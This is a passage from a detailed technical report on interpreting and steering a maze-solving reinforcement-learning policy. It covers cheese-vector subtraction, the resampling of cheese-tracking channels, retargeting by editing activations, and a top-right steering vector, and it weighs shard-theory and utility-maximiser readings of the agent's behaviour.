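The edited-maze comparisons also suit the question better than the regressions because they measured the probability of the first step toward the cheese at the decision square. The regressions used only whether the mouse eventually reached the cheese, which also depends on every later step. Suppose a mouse always sets out for the cheese but has a 2% chance at each step of turning away for good. It will reach cheese ten steps away 82% of the time and cheese fifty steps away only 36% of the time. A regression would show a strong effect of the number of steps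 to the cheese, even though the mouse always made the same choice at the decision square.

### What straight-line distance implies about discounting

The effects of step counts in the regressions match what we would expect from an agent that discounts fixed values for the cheese and the corner. The agent is less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is more steps away and, if the abandoned feature has been interpreted correctly, more likely to go there when the corner is more steps away.

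The mouse's wait for its reward would not explain a separate effect of straight-line distance, because a straight line through walls has no bearing on how long that wait is. Before the project began, Alex had proposed testing for this effect, based on shard theory. In training, cheese that was a short walk away was usually also close in the image, so either kind of closeness could have become a cue.

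The evidence for the effect he proposed, the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese, is weak. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in the first batch of runs and did not lower it in the second. Peli and Alex therefore express low confidence in it, and Alex later regretted making it a headline result. Mini and colleagues are more confident in their main text, where they conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, but they are more cautious in their appendix. Peli and Alex suspect that the effect would be clearer in the action logits near the decision square than in whether the mouse reached the cheese.

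The straight-line distance from cheese to corner is stronger evidence against simple discounting. Greater distance made the agent less likely to choose the cheese. If this distance were only a stand-in for the number of steps between cheese and corner, a discounting agent should show the opposite effect, because with the walk to the cheese held fixed, more steps between the two mean a longer walk to the corner. When Peli and Alex included both measures, the coefficient of the straight-line distance fell from −1.405 to −2.181.

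A more elaborate utility function could still account for this. Peli and Alex's example rewards the agent on every turn for closeness to the corner and for being on the cheese. If D is its distance from the corner, counted as at least 1, one version is

value per turn = 1/D + 0.85 if the agent is on the cheese

with invented constants. Staying at the corner is worth 1 per turn. Staying on cheese five squares from the corner is worth 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05, while staying on cheese twenty squares away is worth only 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90. The agent prefers the nearer cheese to the corner and the corner to the farther cheese, although the cheese itself always adds 0.85. Discounting then makes the number of steps matter as well. The agent must not know that reaching the cheese ends the run, since otherwise it could not expect to collect the reward turn after turn.

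Peli and Alex did not fit this function to the mazes. They argue for shards partly because they expect that a utility function that predicts well would need an odd mixture of distances, and that it would be simpler to describe the parts as learned influences, each tied to conditions from training. One reader objected that several factors can affect an agent's choices even if it acts optimally for some reward function. That is true, and Peli and Alex do not claim otherwise. They ask which description gives the best systematic approximation of the behaviour, and answering that would require comparing the predictions of both on the same mazes.

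Another reader thought the network was too weak to support general conclusions and predicted that more capable agents would look more like utility maximisers. Alex answered that the network reaches the cheese in nearly every training run, as does one with a quarter as many channels in each layer. The network is evidently large enough for its training task, but we can't tell from its size whether that task was varied enough to produce a more consistent goal.

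### A gate or a shared influence

Shard theory predicts that the cheese influence is strongest in mazes that resemble training, and the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner fits this well. In the additive equation, the cheese gate would be almost fully open when the cheese is near the corner and more closed when it is far away. But the same regression result could arise without a gate.

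Suppose the cheese always adds 2 to the logit of the step toward it, and the corner pull favours any path that leads up and to the right. In one maze, the path to the cheese also leads toward the upper right, so the corner pull adds 1.5 to that step and 2.5 to the step toward the corner itself. The log-odds of the cheese step over the corner step are 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, which gives a 73% chance of taking the cheese path. In another maze, the cheese lies toward the bottom, and the corner pull adds nothing to the step toward it. The log-odds are then 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the chance falls to 38%. The mouse is less likely to go toward cheese that lies away from the corner, even though the cheese influence is equally strong in both mazes.

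Another possibility is that the network has a single attraction toward the upper right rather than two separate influences, and that seeing cheese amplifies it. An edit that weakened the corner pull would then also weaken the response to cheese, so the effects would not add up as the equation requires.

The published regressions can't distinguish these possibilities, partly because they contain no interaction terms. An interaction term is the product of two features, and it lets the effect of one depend on the value of the other. Suppose the cheese contribution before gating is 4 at ten steps and 2 at thirty, and the gate is 1 near the corner and 0.25 far from it. The extra twenty steps then lower the log-odds by 2 near the corner but by only 0.5 far from it. A regression without interaction terms fits one slope to both cases, so it would miss this difference. The published accuracy of 82.4%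 shows that the choice depends on the maze, but it doesn't show that the influences behind the choice add up.

A more direct comparison would use the same maze with and without its cheese. Without the cheese, the log-odds between the two first steps at the decision square show what the walls and the corner pull contribute. The change in log-odds when the cheese is added shows what the cheese contributes. If that change is larger in mazes where the cheese is near the corner, the cheese's influence depends on context. If it is about the same everywhere, the corner pull alone could explain why the mouse so often ignores distant cheese.

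## Subtracting the cheese vector

Mini and colleagues approximated a comparison of the same maze with and without cheese by editing the network's activations. They measured how the cheese changes the activations, then subtracted that change while the mouse walked through the maze with the cheese still visible. The mouse ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top-right region. This was the first edit the team tried, and it needed no retraining.

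### Computing and applying the vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two images of one maze, both with the mouse on its starting square at the bottom left. One image contains the cheese and the other doesn't, but they are otherwise identical.
2. Run the network once on each image and record the 32,768 activations at the layer described earlier.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, number by number. The result is the cheese vector for that maze.
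4. Run the network in the maze with the cheese. At every position of the mouse, subtract the cheese vector from the activations at that layer and let the later layers finish the computation.

The vector stays the same however far the mouse walks. Write A(c, x) for the activations with the cheese at c and the mouse at x, ∅ for a missing cheese, and s for the starting square. The cheese vector v and the edited activations A′ are then

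v = A(c, s) − A(∅, s)

A′(c, x) = A(c, x) + α × v

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector and setting it to +1 adds it. Mini and colleagues tried to optimise α, but doing so made no appreciable difference.

They illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary layer of two activations. Suppose the image with cheese produces (1, 3) and the image without cheese produces (0, 2). The cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Later, when the mouse is in the top-right corner, the maze with cheese produces (0, 0). The edit subtracts the cheese vector, giving (0, 0) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the later layers compute the action from the result.

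At the starting square, the edit trivially restores the activations without cheese, because it subtracts exactly what the cheese added there: (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). In the top-right corner, the edit still subtracts the difference measured at the starting square. The result, (−1, −1), may or may not match what the network would compute in that corner without the cheese, because the example doesn't specify those activations.

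### Results at decision squares

Each maze has a seed, a number that determines what the random generator produces. Mini and colleagues tested the edit on seeds 0 to 99 and compared the action probabilities at the decision square. The median probability of the step toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the step toward the corner rose substantially, while the probability of anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The edit noticeably raised the probability of the cheese step only in seed 16, and then by just 0.005. (Some random mazes have no decision square, so the medians may come from fewer than 100 values.)

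In log-odds, the two medians are

log(0.81 / 0.19) ≈ 1.45

log(0.03 / 0.97) ≈ −3.48

These values are the log-odds of the cheese step against all other actions combined, not against the corner step alone. The second value is also imprecise, because any median between 0.025 and 0.035 rounds to 0.03, so the log-odds could be anywhere from about −3.66 to −3.32.

The medians differ by 4.93, which shows that the effect is large, but the drop in a typical maze may not be 4.93, and the drop in any particular maze can't be calculated from the medians. Suppose three mazes have log-odds of 1, 2 and 6 before the edit and −3, −4 and 0 after it. The medians are 2 and −3, a difference of 5, but the individual drops are 4, 6 and 6, with a median of 6.

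### Two controls

General damage from a large disturbance in the middle of the network is a poor explanation for why the mouse doesn't reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested this explanation by instead adding random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector's entries to the activations. The policy became somewhat incoherent, with small, scattered arrows in the vector-field plot. After the cheese vector is subtracted, the mouse still finds its way through the maze but goes somewhere else.

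The random numbers are an imperfect control, however. Removing the cheese from an image can change only the activations near the cheese, so many entries of the cheese vector are exactly zero. If the random numbers covered the whole layer, they also disturbed activations that respond to distant walls. A closer control would shuffle the cheese vector's entries among the channels at each position, which would keep the size and location of the disturbance the same.

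The second control was to add the vector, which had almost no effect. This is evidence against the team's first hypothesis, that the vector represents a general motivation to seek cheese, because adding it should then have made the mouse seek cheese more. The result is also relevant to whether the later layers respond linearly. Peli then proposed that the vector affects the detection of cheese at one place in the image. If so, subtracting it would remove the signal that cheese is there, while adding it would only strengthen a signal that was already clear.

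### Transfer between mazes

Peli's hypothesis predicts that one maze's cheese vector will work in another maze if the cheese is in the same place in both pictures, and will usually fail otherwise. A general motivation to seek cheese should not depend on where the cheese is.

The vector from seed 0 had no effect in seed 3 but worked in seed 795, where the cheese is in the same position as in seed 0 and the walls differ in layout and colour. Vectors also often transferred when the cheese positions differed by up to two squares horizontally and vertically. Two squares correspond to only about 1.3 positions in the 16 by 16 grid, so the activation patterns probably still overlap a good deal.

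The vector failed to transfer in seed 3, where the mouse still responded to cheese at one location after the team subtracted the vector for another. A vector that reduced interest in cheese generally would have weakened this response too. The successful transfer in seed 795 is less striking because the unedited mouse was only weakly attracted to the cheese, so the edit had little to remove. Mini and colleagues describe their evidence on transfer as qualitative and don't report how often transfer succeeds at each distance.

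### When subtraction must equal hiding the cheese

If subtracting the vector removes only the detection of cheese, the edited network should behave exactly like the unedited network in the same maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues report that it often does. They show matching vector fields for seeds 0 and 12, but the fields differ for seed 7. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the subtraction does.

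The following derivation of when the two should match is this report's own. Let E(x) be the cheese's effect on the activations when the mouse is at x:

E(x) = A(c, x) − A(∅, x)

The cheese vector is E(s), the same effect measured at the start. Subtracting it gives

A(c, x) − E(s) = A(∅, x) + [E(x) − E(s)]

The edited activations therefore equal the activations for the maze without cheese plus an error, E(x) − E(s). At the starting square, x = s, so the error is zero. Every path from the image to the actions passes through this layer, so the action probabilities at the start must also equal those without cheese. This would hold in any network with such a layer, whatever it had learned.

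Away from the start, the match is exact if the cheese's effect on the activations does not depend on where the mouse is. Written out, the error is

A(c, x) − A(∅, x) − A(c, s) + A(∅, s)

This has the same form as the interaction contrast, with activations in place of log-odds. The two changes are adding the cheese and moving the mouse. If their effects on the activations add up, subtracting the vector is the same as hiding the cheese.

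### How far the cheese and the mouse reach

Convolution guarantees a zero error when the cheese and the mouse are far enough apart. Each activation depends only on a limited part of the image, its receptive field. If the cheese is outside that field, it has no effect on the activation, wherever the mouse is. If the cheese is inside the field but the mouse's starting and current positions are both outside it, the cheese has the same effect for both positions. An error can therefore arise only in activations whose field contains the cheese and at least one of the mouse's two positions.

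The architecture determines the width of the receptive field. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the same block design. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) lists 3 by 3 convolutions for a network of this type, and the source code of duo_ai, a software package with the same kind of block, uses 3 by 3 windows for pooling as well. Each operation therefore adds one neighbour on either side, but each pooling step doubles the distance between neighbours in the original image. If the maze network uses these window sizes, its receptive field grows as follows.

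| Operation | Pixels between neighbours beforehand | Width of field afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 3 pixels |
| First pooling | 1 | 5 pixels |
| Four convolutions in two residual blocks | 2 | 21 pixels |
| Convolution opening the second IMPALA block | 2 | 25 pixels |
| Second pooling | 2 | 29 pixels |
| Two convolutions in the next residual block | 4 | 45 pixels |

At the last row, neighbouring activations are 4 pixels apart, so a pixel in the middle of the image can affect 11 or 12 positions along each side of the 16 by 16 grid. Mini and colleagues give a slightly lower figure for cheese in the middle of the image, 10 by 10 positions, or 100 of the 256 in each channel. Cheese in a corner affects only about 5 by 5, because the rest of the area it could affect falls outside the image.

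Two regions 10 positions wide cannot overlap if their centres are at least 10 positions apart horizontally or vertically. That distance is 40 pixels, or about 16 maze squares (about 18 by the stricter count from the table). The guarantee therefore applies only if the cheese is at least 16 squares, horizontally or vertically, from the starting square and from the mouse's current square. This requires a maze of at least 17 by 17, and even in a large maze the guarantee fails as the mouse approaches the cheese.

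Within the overlap, the error can still be small or zero. The contributions of the cheese and the mouse add up in a convolution, which is a weighted sum, but may not in a ReLU or a pooling step. Six ReLUs and two pooling steps come before this layer. Suppose a ReLU's input is 0.5 from the walls, the cheese adds 1, and a nearby mouse subtracts 2. With the mouse at a distant starting square, the cheese raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5, an effect of 1. With the mouse nearby, the output is 0 with or without the cheese, so the cheese has no effect. Subtracting the stored effect of 1 gives −1, but hiding the cheese gives 0.

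Errors of this kind are probably smaller at long range, because pixels at the edge of an activation's receptive field usually have much less influence on it than pixels near the centre. Far fewer chains of weights connect the edge pixels to the activation.

### Checking the derivation on three mazes

Mini and colleagues give the sizes of the mazes for seeds 7 and 12. The maze for seed 0 is apparently 13 by 13, since they group it with mazes of that size.

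| Maze | Size | Greatest possible separation along a row or column | Subtraction compared with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 12 | 23 by 23 | 22 squares | Match |
| Seed 0 | 13 by 13 | 12 squares | Match |
| Seed 7 | 5 by 5 | 4 squares | Mismatch |

The seed 12 maze is large enough for the guarantee to apply to some squares, depending on where the cheese is. The guarantee can't apply to squares near the cheese, yet the reported match covers the whole vector field. So the error near the cheese must either be small for some other reason or have little effect on the later layers.

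In seed 0 the guarantee applies nowhere. The match is still consistent with the derivation, whose condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the distance between the cheese and the mouse cannot fully explain it. Their effects apparently stay fairly separate at this layer of the network even where their regions overlap.

The mismatch in seed 7 is the least surprising. The cheese and the mouse are never more than four squares apart along a row or column, which is less than three positions in the grid, so their regions overlap almost completely both when the team computes the vector and when it applies the edit.

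Three mazes chosen as illustrations cannot establish a trend with size. A direct test would be to run the network with and without the cheese at every mouse position in many mazes, and plot the magnitude of E(x) − E(s) against the mouse's distance from the cheese. The error should be exactly zero where the regions do not overlap at either mouse position, and generally largest when the mouse is near the cheese.

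This derivation doesn't guarantee that the cheese vector will transfer to seed 795. For the transfer to work, the cheese's effect had to be about the same with a different set of walls, and walls lie within nearly every receptive field. The result suggests that the cheese's effect at this layer depends mainly on where the cheese is, but only for the pairs of mazes that the team tried.

### Subtracting at other layers

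A reader of the first account predicted that the edit would work almost anywhere in the network. The reader argued that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would remove it from the picture, so the mouse would behave as if the cheese weren't there. Subtracting it at later layers should have much the same effect as long as the network is still mostly decoding the image. The layer at which subtraction stops working would then mark where the agent has begun to plan its moves.

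The first part of the argument is consistent with the derivation. In the image, the cheese and the mouse occupy different pixels unless they are very close together, so the error is almost always zero. Their regions of influence then grow with each layer. The receptive field is 45 pixels wide at the layer the team edited, and the first convolution of the third IMPALA block widens it to 69, wider than the whole image. After the final flattening step, every number can depend on both the cheese and the mouse.

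But this also weakens the conclusion about planning. The edit could stop working because the cheese and the mouse affect the same activations, even in layers that only decode the image. It could also keep working after planning has begun, if the network calculates the contributions of the cheese and the corner separately and adds them later. To locate planning, researchers would need evidence of what the activations represent at each layer, as well as where the edit fails.

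### What the subtraction tests

The dependence on location, the weak effect of adding the vector and the frequent match with hiding the cheese all suggest that subtraction mostly removes a detected object. Mini and colleagues similarly write that the edit "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location". A separate dispute concerns whether one channel within the layer represents a belief about the cheese or part of a motivation to seek it. The corner pull remains after the edit, so it does not require the network to detect any cheese.

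This fits shard theory's additive picture, in which the log-odds of the cheese step are the cheese contribution C minus the opposing contribution K, mainly the corner pull. The edit removes C. If both medians came from one maze, K would be 3.48 and C would be 1.45 + 3.48 = 4.93. But some values of C and K would fit any two measurements, so checking whether the influences add up still requires the four-condition test.

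A fallback rule would produce the same result. Suppose the network takes the cheese path 81% of the time when it detects suitable cheese, and otherwise follows a separate routine that takes that path 3% of the time. Removing the cheese signal would then lower the probability from 81% to 3%, even though the two routines never combine.

The figures fit less well with the simple switch described earlier, in which only the stronger of two fixed influences decides. If the probability fell from 0.81 to 0.03 in a single maze, the cheese influence would have to be 1.45 and the corner influence weaker. But removing the cheese could then lower the probability only to 0.19. The two medians don't rule out this switch because they may come from different mazes, but the probabilities for individual mazes could.

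Those individual values could also help answer the question the regressions left open, whether the cheese influence is weaker when the cheese is far from the corner. Each maze gives one drop in log-odds at the decision square, and plotting the drops against the distance from cheese to corner would show whether they shrink as the distance grows. The published medians can't show this because they combine mazes at all distances. For an exact measurement, researchers could compute a new cheese vector with the mouse on the decision square, because subtracting it there would be equivalent to hiding the cheese in every maze.

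## Redirecting the agent through the channels that track the cheese

The cheese vector spans all 128 channels of the layer, so subtracting it doesn't show which channels the later layers use to locate the cheese. Peli looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55's activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's attraction to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else in its behaviour seemed to change.

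### Eleven channels found by eye

In channel 55, the cheese shows up as a small patch of values around 0.6 on a background of about −0.2. When the cheese moves left in the maze, the patch moves left in the grid. Peli and Alex inspected all 128 channels for this behaviour and found it in eleven: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues call the representation redundant, which would explain why removing channel 55 alone had so little effect.

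Selecting channels by eye could miss some that carry information about the cheese in a pattern too faint or too spread out to notice. The eleven selected channels differ in their effects. Editing channel 88 affects the mouse much as editing channel 55 does, while channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze.

The negative background values could matter too. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, but the residual addition carries negative values past it to the convolution that opens the third IMPALA block. To test this, the team set the whole channel to −0.2 except for one large positive value. The mouse headed for the place that value marked about as often as when the team changed only the one activation. It was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the patch that marked the cheese. The positive values therefore seem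 to account for most of the channel's effect.

### Replacing activations with those from another maze

If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, it shouldn't matter which maze their activations come from, as long as the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, an idea they took from a technique called causal scrubbing:

1. Run the network on a second maze and store the activations of the eleven channels.
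2. Run it on the original maze as far as the same layer, and overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values.
3. Leave the other 117 channels alone and let the later layers finish the computation.

Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

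Even a perfect set of cheese channels would not produce 100% in the first condition, because a mouse that already prefers the corner path has no reason to change when the apparent cheese moves from one remote place to another. The 11% is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, which predicts zero. Mini and colleagues infer that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's location. Some of these changes may be small shifts between two almost equally probable actions, which count toward the 11% just as complete reversals do.

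A second test covered every free square in each of the first 30 seeds. It measured the average change in action probabilities and included a control with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese makes a difference of 0.38 points when the cheese-tracking channels are replaced, and almost none when the others are. But Mini and colleagues found the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. With the cheese in the same place, replacing the cheese-tracking channels should have had hardly any effect, yet it changed behaviour more than replacing channels the hypothesis doesn't cover.

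They suggest that the channels they picked have an unusually large influence on the actions. A comparison with one randomly chosen channel, number 52, supports this. Replacing channel 55's activations changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while replacing channel 52's changed them by 0.06% in both cases. A larger influence can explain why the first row of the table is higher than the second, but it can't explain why 0.88% is not close to zero, because replacing a channel's activations with identical ones changes nothing, however influential the channel is.

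The position of the mouse may account for part of the remainder. The team stored one set of activations from the second maze and reused it for every position of the mouse in the first. If the mouse's position also affects these channels, the stored values would be slightly wrong for most positions, even with the cheese in the right place.

Mini and colleagues also point out that the average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones. Suppose a maze has 100 free squares, and the edit moves 80 percentage points of probability from the cheese step to the corner step at the decision square and changes nothing elsewhere. The mouse's destination has probably changed, yet the average share of probability moved is only 0.8%. This may be why the test at decision squares gave a clearer result. Replacement from mazes with the cheese in the same place had little more than a quarter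 of the effect of replacement from the other mazes at decision squares, compared with 70% when averaged over all squares.

The mouse's response also depended on where the cheese was in the maze that supplied the stored activations, which neither average shows. When that cheese was near the top-right corner, the mouse went to its location. When it was in the bottom right, the mouse usually ignored the location and went to the top right. The mouse responds to real cheese in those places in much the same way.

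### Setting the activations by hand

Mini and colleagues could retarget the mouse without a second maze. They chose a square, found the corresponding position in channel 55's 16 by 16 grid, and set the activation there to +5.5. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The value of 5.5 is about nine times what real cheese produces in that channel. The team chose it after trying different values on seed 0 and finding that a high one worked better. A single edited activation has to stand in for a patch of positive values in each of eleven channels, so at its normal strength it would supply only a small part of the usual signal. The better results at a high value therefore do not necessarily mean that stronger cheese activations attract the agent more.

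The edited mouse still found its way through the corridors. If the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was, a false position in channel 55 that contradicted the other ten channels could have ruined its navigation. The result is some evidence for the restriction that editing the cheese influence should leave the rest of the decision unchanged.

In a second version, the team set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0, and in a third they set one in each of seven channels they call "effective" to +2.3. On average, editing all eleven channels worked best and editing channel 55 alone worked worst. Mini and colleagues stress that the single-channel edit did worse despite its larger value of 5.5. That edit was smaller than the eleven-channel edit if measured by the sum of the values (5.5 versus 11), but larger if measured by vector length (5.5 versus √11, or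 about 3.3).

### Scoring a path

To compare the edits, Mini and colleagues needed a measure of how strongly a policy leads the mouse to a given square. The probability of walking straight there is the product of the probabilities of the correct action at each step, and this shrinks as the path gets longer. They therefore take the geometric mean, which they call the normalized path probability. For a path of t steps,

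P_path = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where p_i is the probability of the correct action at step i. If every step has a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8 whether the path has five steps or fifty.

The team removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes, then tried to redirect the mouse to every square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. They show the results for the unedited network as a heatmap and give no average, so readers can't tell from these scores how much either edit improves on it.

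The scores look higher than the chances of success they represent. Over ten steps, they would correspond to

0.647^10 ≈ 0.013

0.695^10 ≈ 0.026

or a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking the whole path without a single deviation. (These are illustrations, since each average combines paths of many lengths.) A small advantage per step doubles the chance over ten steps.

A low figure for the whole path does not have to mean that the mouse fails to arrive. If it takes the correct step 70% of the time and otherwise stands still, it will always get there eventually, but its score is 0.7 and its chance of ten correct actions in a row is 2.8%. The opposite error is also possible. Suppose nine of ten steps have a probability of 0.95, but at the one fork where the corner path branches off the correct step has a probability of 0.05. The mouse almost always goes to the corner, yet the score is

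(0.95^9 × 0.05)^(1/10) ≈ 0.71

This is higher than either published average. The score averages the pull along a path, so it can obscure a single decisive wrong turn.

Placing real cheese on the target square produced higher scores than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. This is plausible because real cheese could affect all 128 channels, while the edits changed at most eleven. But the edits may also have scored lower because they were crude, with a single raised value in each channel instead of the natural patch. To separate the two explanations, one could copy the eleven channels from a run with cheese on the target square and score the result in the same way. If real cheese still did better, the difference would have to come from the other channels.

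### Where the corner pull wins

Retargeting works best along the route the mouse would take anyway. Mini and colleagues define the top-right path as the path from the start to the top-right corner, and measure each target's distance from it in steps. When they edit the seven effective channels, the average score is about 0.9 for targets on the path. It falls below 0.3 at 25 steps and levels off around 0.2 farther out.

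The failures look much like those with real cheese. When the team reused the same edited positions in other mazes of the same size, the mouse often went to the top right instead of to a distant target, and in some mazes its most probable route did not change. When a reader asked how often an edit could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes, Turner guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but he had not run the statistics.

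Part of this decline would occur without the edit, because the unedited mouse is also less likely to walk to squares far from the top-right path. Mini and colleagues control for this by dividing each target's edited score by its unedited score. The average ratio peaks at about 5 for targets near the path and falls with distance, but stays above 1 throughout. They conclude that retargeting makes a square easier to reach whatever its distance from the path. This holds for the average at each distance, but not necessarily for every square. For example, ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 5 average 2, even though the edit made two of the three targets harder to reach.

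### What the ratio implies about additivity

Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes it easier to compare with the additive equation. If p_i is the unedited probability of the correct action at step i and p_i′ the edited one, then

log(P_path′ / P_path) = (1/t) × sum over steps of (log p_i′ − log p_i)

The log of the ratio of two geometric means is therefore the difference in average log-probability. If the ratio is 5, the edit raised the log-probability of the correct action by an average of log 5, or about 1.6, per step. The unedited score must also have been at most 0.2, since no score can exceed 1.

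But the additive equation is about log-odds, and the two scales agree only when probabilities are small. Suppose an edit adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of the correct action against all the others, wherever the mouse is. The table shows the resulting ratio for four invented starting probabilities.

| Unedited probability | Edited probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 1.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
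| 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 6.9 |

The ratio changes from row to row even though the edit contributes the same amount each time, so a changing ratio is not in itself evidence against additivity. A constant ratio is not always evidence for additivity either. It means a nearly constant shift in log-odds if all the unedited probabilities are small, but if they range from 0.1 to 0.9, the shift must differ between them.

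The ratio also saturates, or flattens, near a probability of 1, which makes it hard to tell how strong an edit is. From a starting probability of 0.90, a shift of 2 in log-odds gives a ratio of 1.09 and a shift of 4 gives 1.11. On the top-right path, where the unedited mouse already takes most of the correct steps, the ratio is almost useless for measuring the size of the cheese contribution.

Farther away, the ratio is more informative. A constant shift should make it rise as the unedited probability falls, then level off at e², or about 7.4 in this example. The published curve rises near the path but then declines. If the unedited probabilities keep falling with distance, a constant shift cannot produce that decline, so the edit must on average contribute less to the steps toward distant targets.

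This is compatible with additive influences if the cheese gate closes as the apparent cheese gets farther from the corner. But it could have more ordinary causes. Only large mazes contain squares 25 steps from the path, and retargeting generally works less well in large mazes. The edit may also have less influence on steps taken far from the edited position, and long detours contain more of these steps.

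A closer test would measure the shift in log-odds at single decision squares and compare targets at different distances within one maze. This would still show only how the cheese contribution varies from place to place. To find out whether this contribution depends on the strength of the corner pull, an experimenter would have to change the pull while keeping the maze and the target the same.

### A belief about the cheese or a motive to reach it

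One reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's picture of the maze rather than its motivation, and that channel 55 changes in just that way. A forecaster had made the same distinction before the results came out. The forecaster gave a 12% chance of changing what the agent pursues without harming its maze-solving, but counted only edits less trivial than changing where it perceives the cheese.

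Peli answered that the channels do not seem interchangeable. Several of them encode the cheese's position, but each appears to activate one of several cheese-seeking influences, under slightly different conditions. Channel 42's more local effect fits this explanation, though the team had not yet worked out how the later layers use any of the channels.

Turner replied that he uses "motivation" for the whole part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place, and that place depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. By this definition, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be changes part of its motivation. He added that any motivation must be made up of simple operations that do not look like motivation individually, so it is not surprising that one of them just records a location.

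The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts, but argued that a more capable agent makes complicated plans, so changing one of its beliefs would not reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. The reader thought that editing the agent's values might do so. Turner agreed about beliefs, and said he was more interested in how training forms motivations than in this method of control.

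Resampling shows that the cheese-tracking channels mainly carry a location. The mouse ignores a distant location in these channels just as it ignores distant cheese, so whatever makes it respond more to cheese near the corner seems to act on the location after the channels have supplied it, or through other channels. The later layers must also turn the location into a move, and *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looks for that step in the last convolutional layer.

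The distinction between location and motive may be less clear in other networks. In the Heist agent, the channels that several objects share encode which object is present as well as where it is. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a test in a T-shaped maze in which three keys and the gem were placed one at a time at the same spot. The activation of a shared channel differed between the objects, although the agent's position was the same.

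In the additive equation for the maze agent, an edit that only strengthened or weakened the cheese influence would change the size of one term. Moving the apparent cheese changes which step that term makes more likely and, if the gate depends on the cheese's distance from the corner, how much the term counts. If an edit fails to send the mouse to the bottom right, it may still have worked as intended, with the network responding as it does to real cheese there.

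## Adding a pull to the corner and combining it with the cheese vector

Subtracting the cheese vector weakens the response to cheese. The four-condition test also needs a second edit that strengthens the corner pull while the cheese stays in view. Turner reports such an edit in *Maze-solving agents* and combines it with the first. Its clearest effects are in mazes where the unedited mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

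### Mazes in which the mouse reaches neither place

In seed 0, the mouse settles far below the top-right 5 by 5 region, and in seed 22 it heads for a dead end. Mazes like these led Mini and colleagues to say that the agent has more than two goals.

In the right-most column of seed 0, the unedited policy leads the mouse down, away from the corner. This suggests either a third attraction or a corner pull aimed at the wrong place. The simpler explanation, that the mouse has only a corner pull and gets stuck, doesn't fit as well. A mouse that prefers to go up and right could walk into a dead end and stay there, because the network has no memory of having tried it, but it would continue upward when placed above the obstacle.

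A third attraction would not invalidate the four-condition test as long as neither edit changes its contribution to the log-odds, because that contribution then cancels out of the interaction contrast.

### Making the top-right vector

Peli had noticed that the mouse is more likely to go to the top right when the top-right-most square it can reach is closer to the extreme top right. Turner had tried and failed to find a second useful vector in January 2023. When a colleague argued that the method should yield more than the cheese vector, Turner used Peli's observation to design a second vector in about five minutes. His first attempt worked, although he had given it a 30% chance.

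To make the vector, Turner edits a maze so that a path leads to a square higher up in the top right. The square must be reachable, since an isolated open square in the corner does not work. He runs the network on the original and edited mazes, with the mouse at the start and the cheese in its original place. The top-right vector is the activations for the edited maze minus those for the original, at the same layer as the cheese vector. He adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at every position of the mouse.

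The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues gives a different formula. Write A(m, c, s) for the activations in maze m with the cheese at c and the mouse at its starting square s, m′ for the edited maze, and ∅ for missing cheese. The two definitions are

Turner's post: A(m′, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

Paper, main text: A(m, c, s) − A(m′, ∅, s)

The appendix to Mini and colleagues' paper and Turner's post both subtract the activations for the original maze from those for the edited maze. The paper's main text subtracts in the opposite order. This is almost certainly a misprint, because adding a vector with that sign would remove the signal of an open corner, whereas Mini and colleagues report that adding their vector attracts the mouse to the corner. The paper's public listing shows a single version, submitted on 12 October 2023, and no correction.

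The formula also differs in leaving the cheese out of the edited maze. With the order put right, adding that vector at the starting square would give

A(m, c, s) + A(m′, ∅, s) − A(m, c, s) = A(m′, ∅, s)

These are the activations for a maze with an open corner and no cheese, so one vector would make both changes. Turner says he left the cheese unchanged, and the rest of this section follows his description. Anyone repeating the experiment should check this in the code, because a vector that also removes the cheese can't be used to change the corner pull separately.

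### Effects in single mazes and across 100

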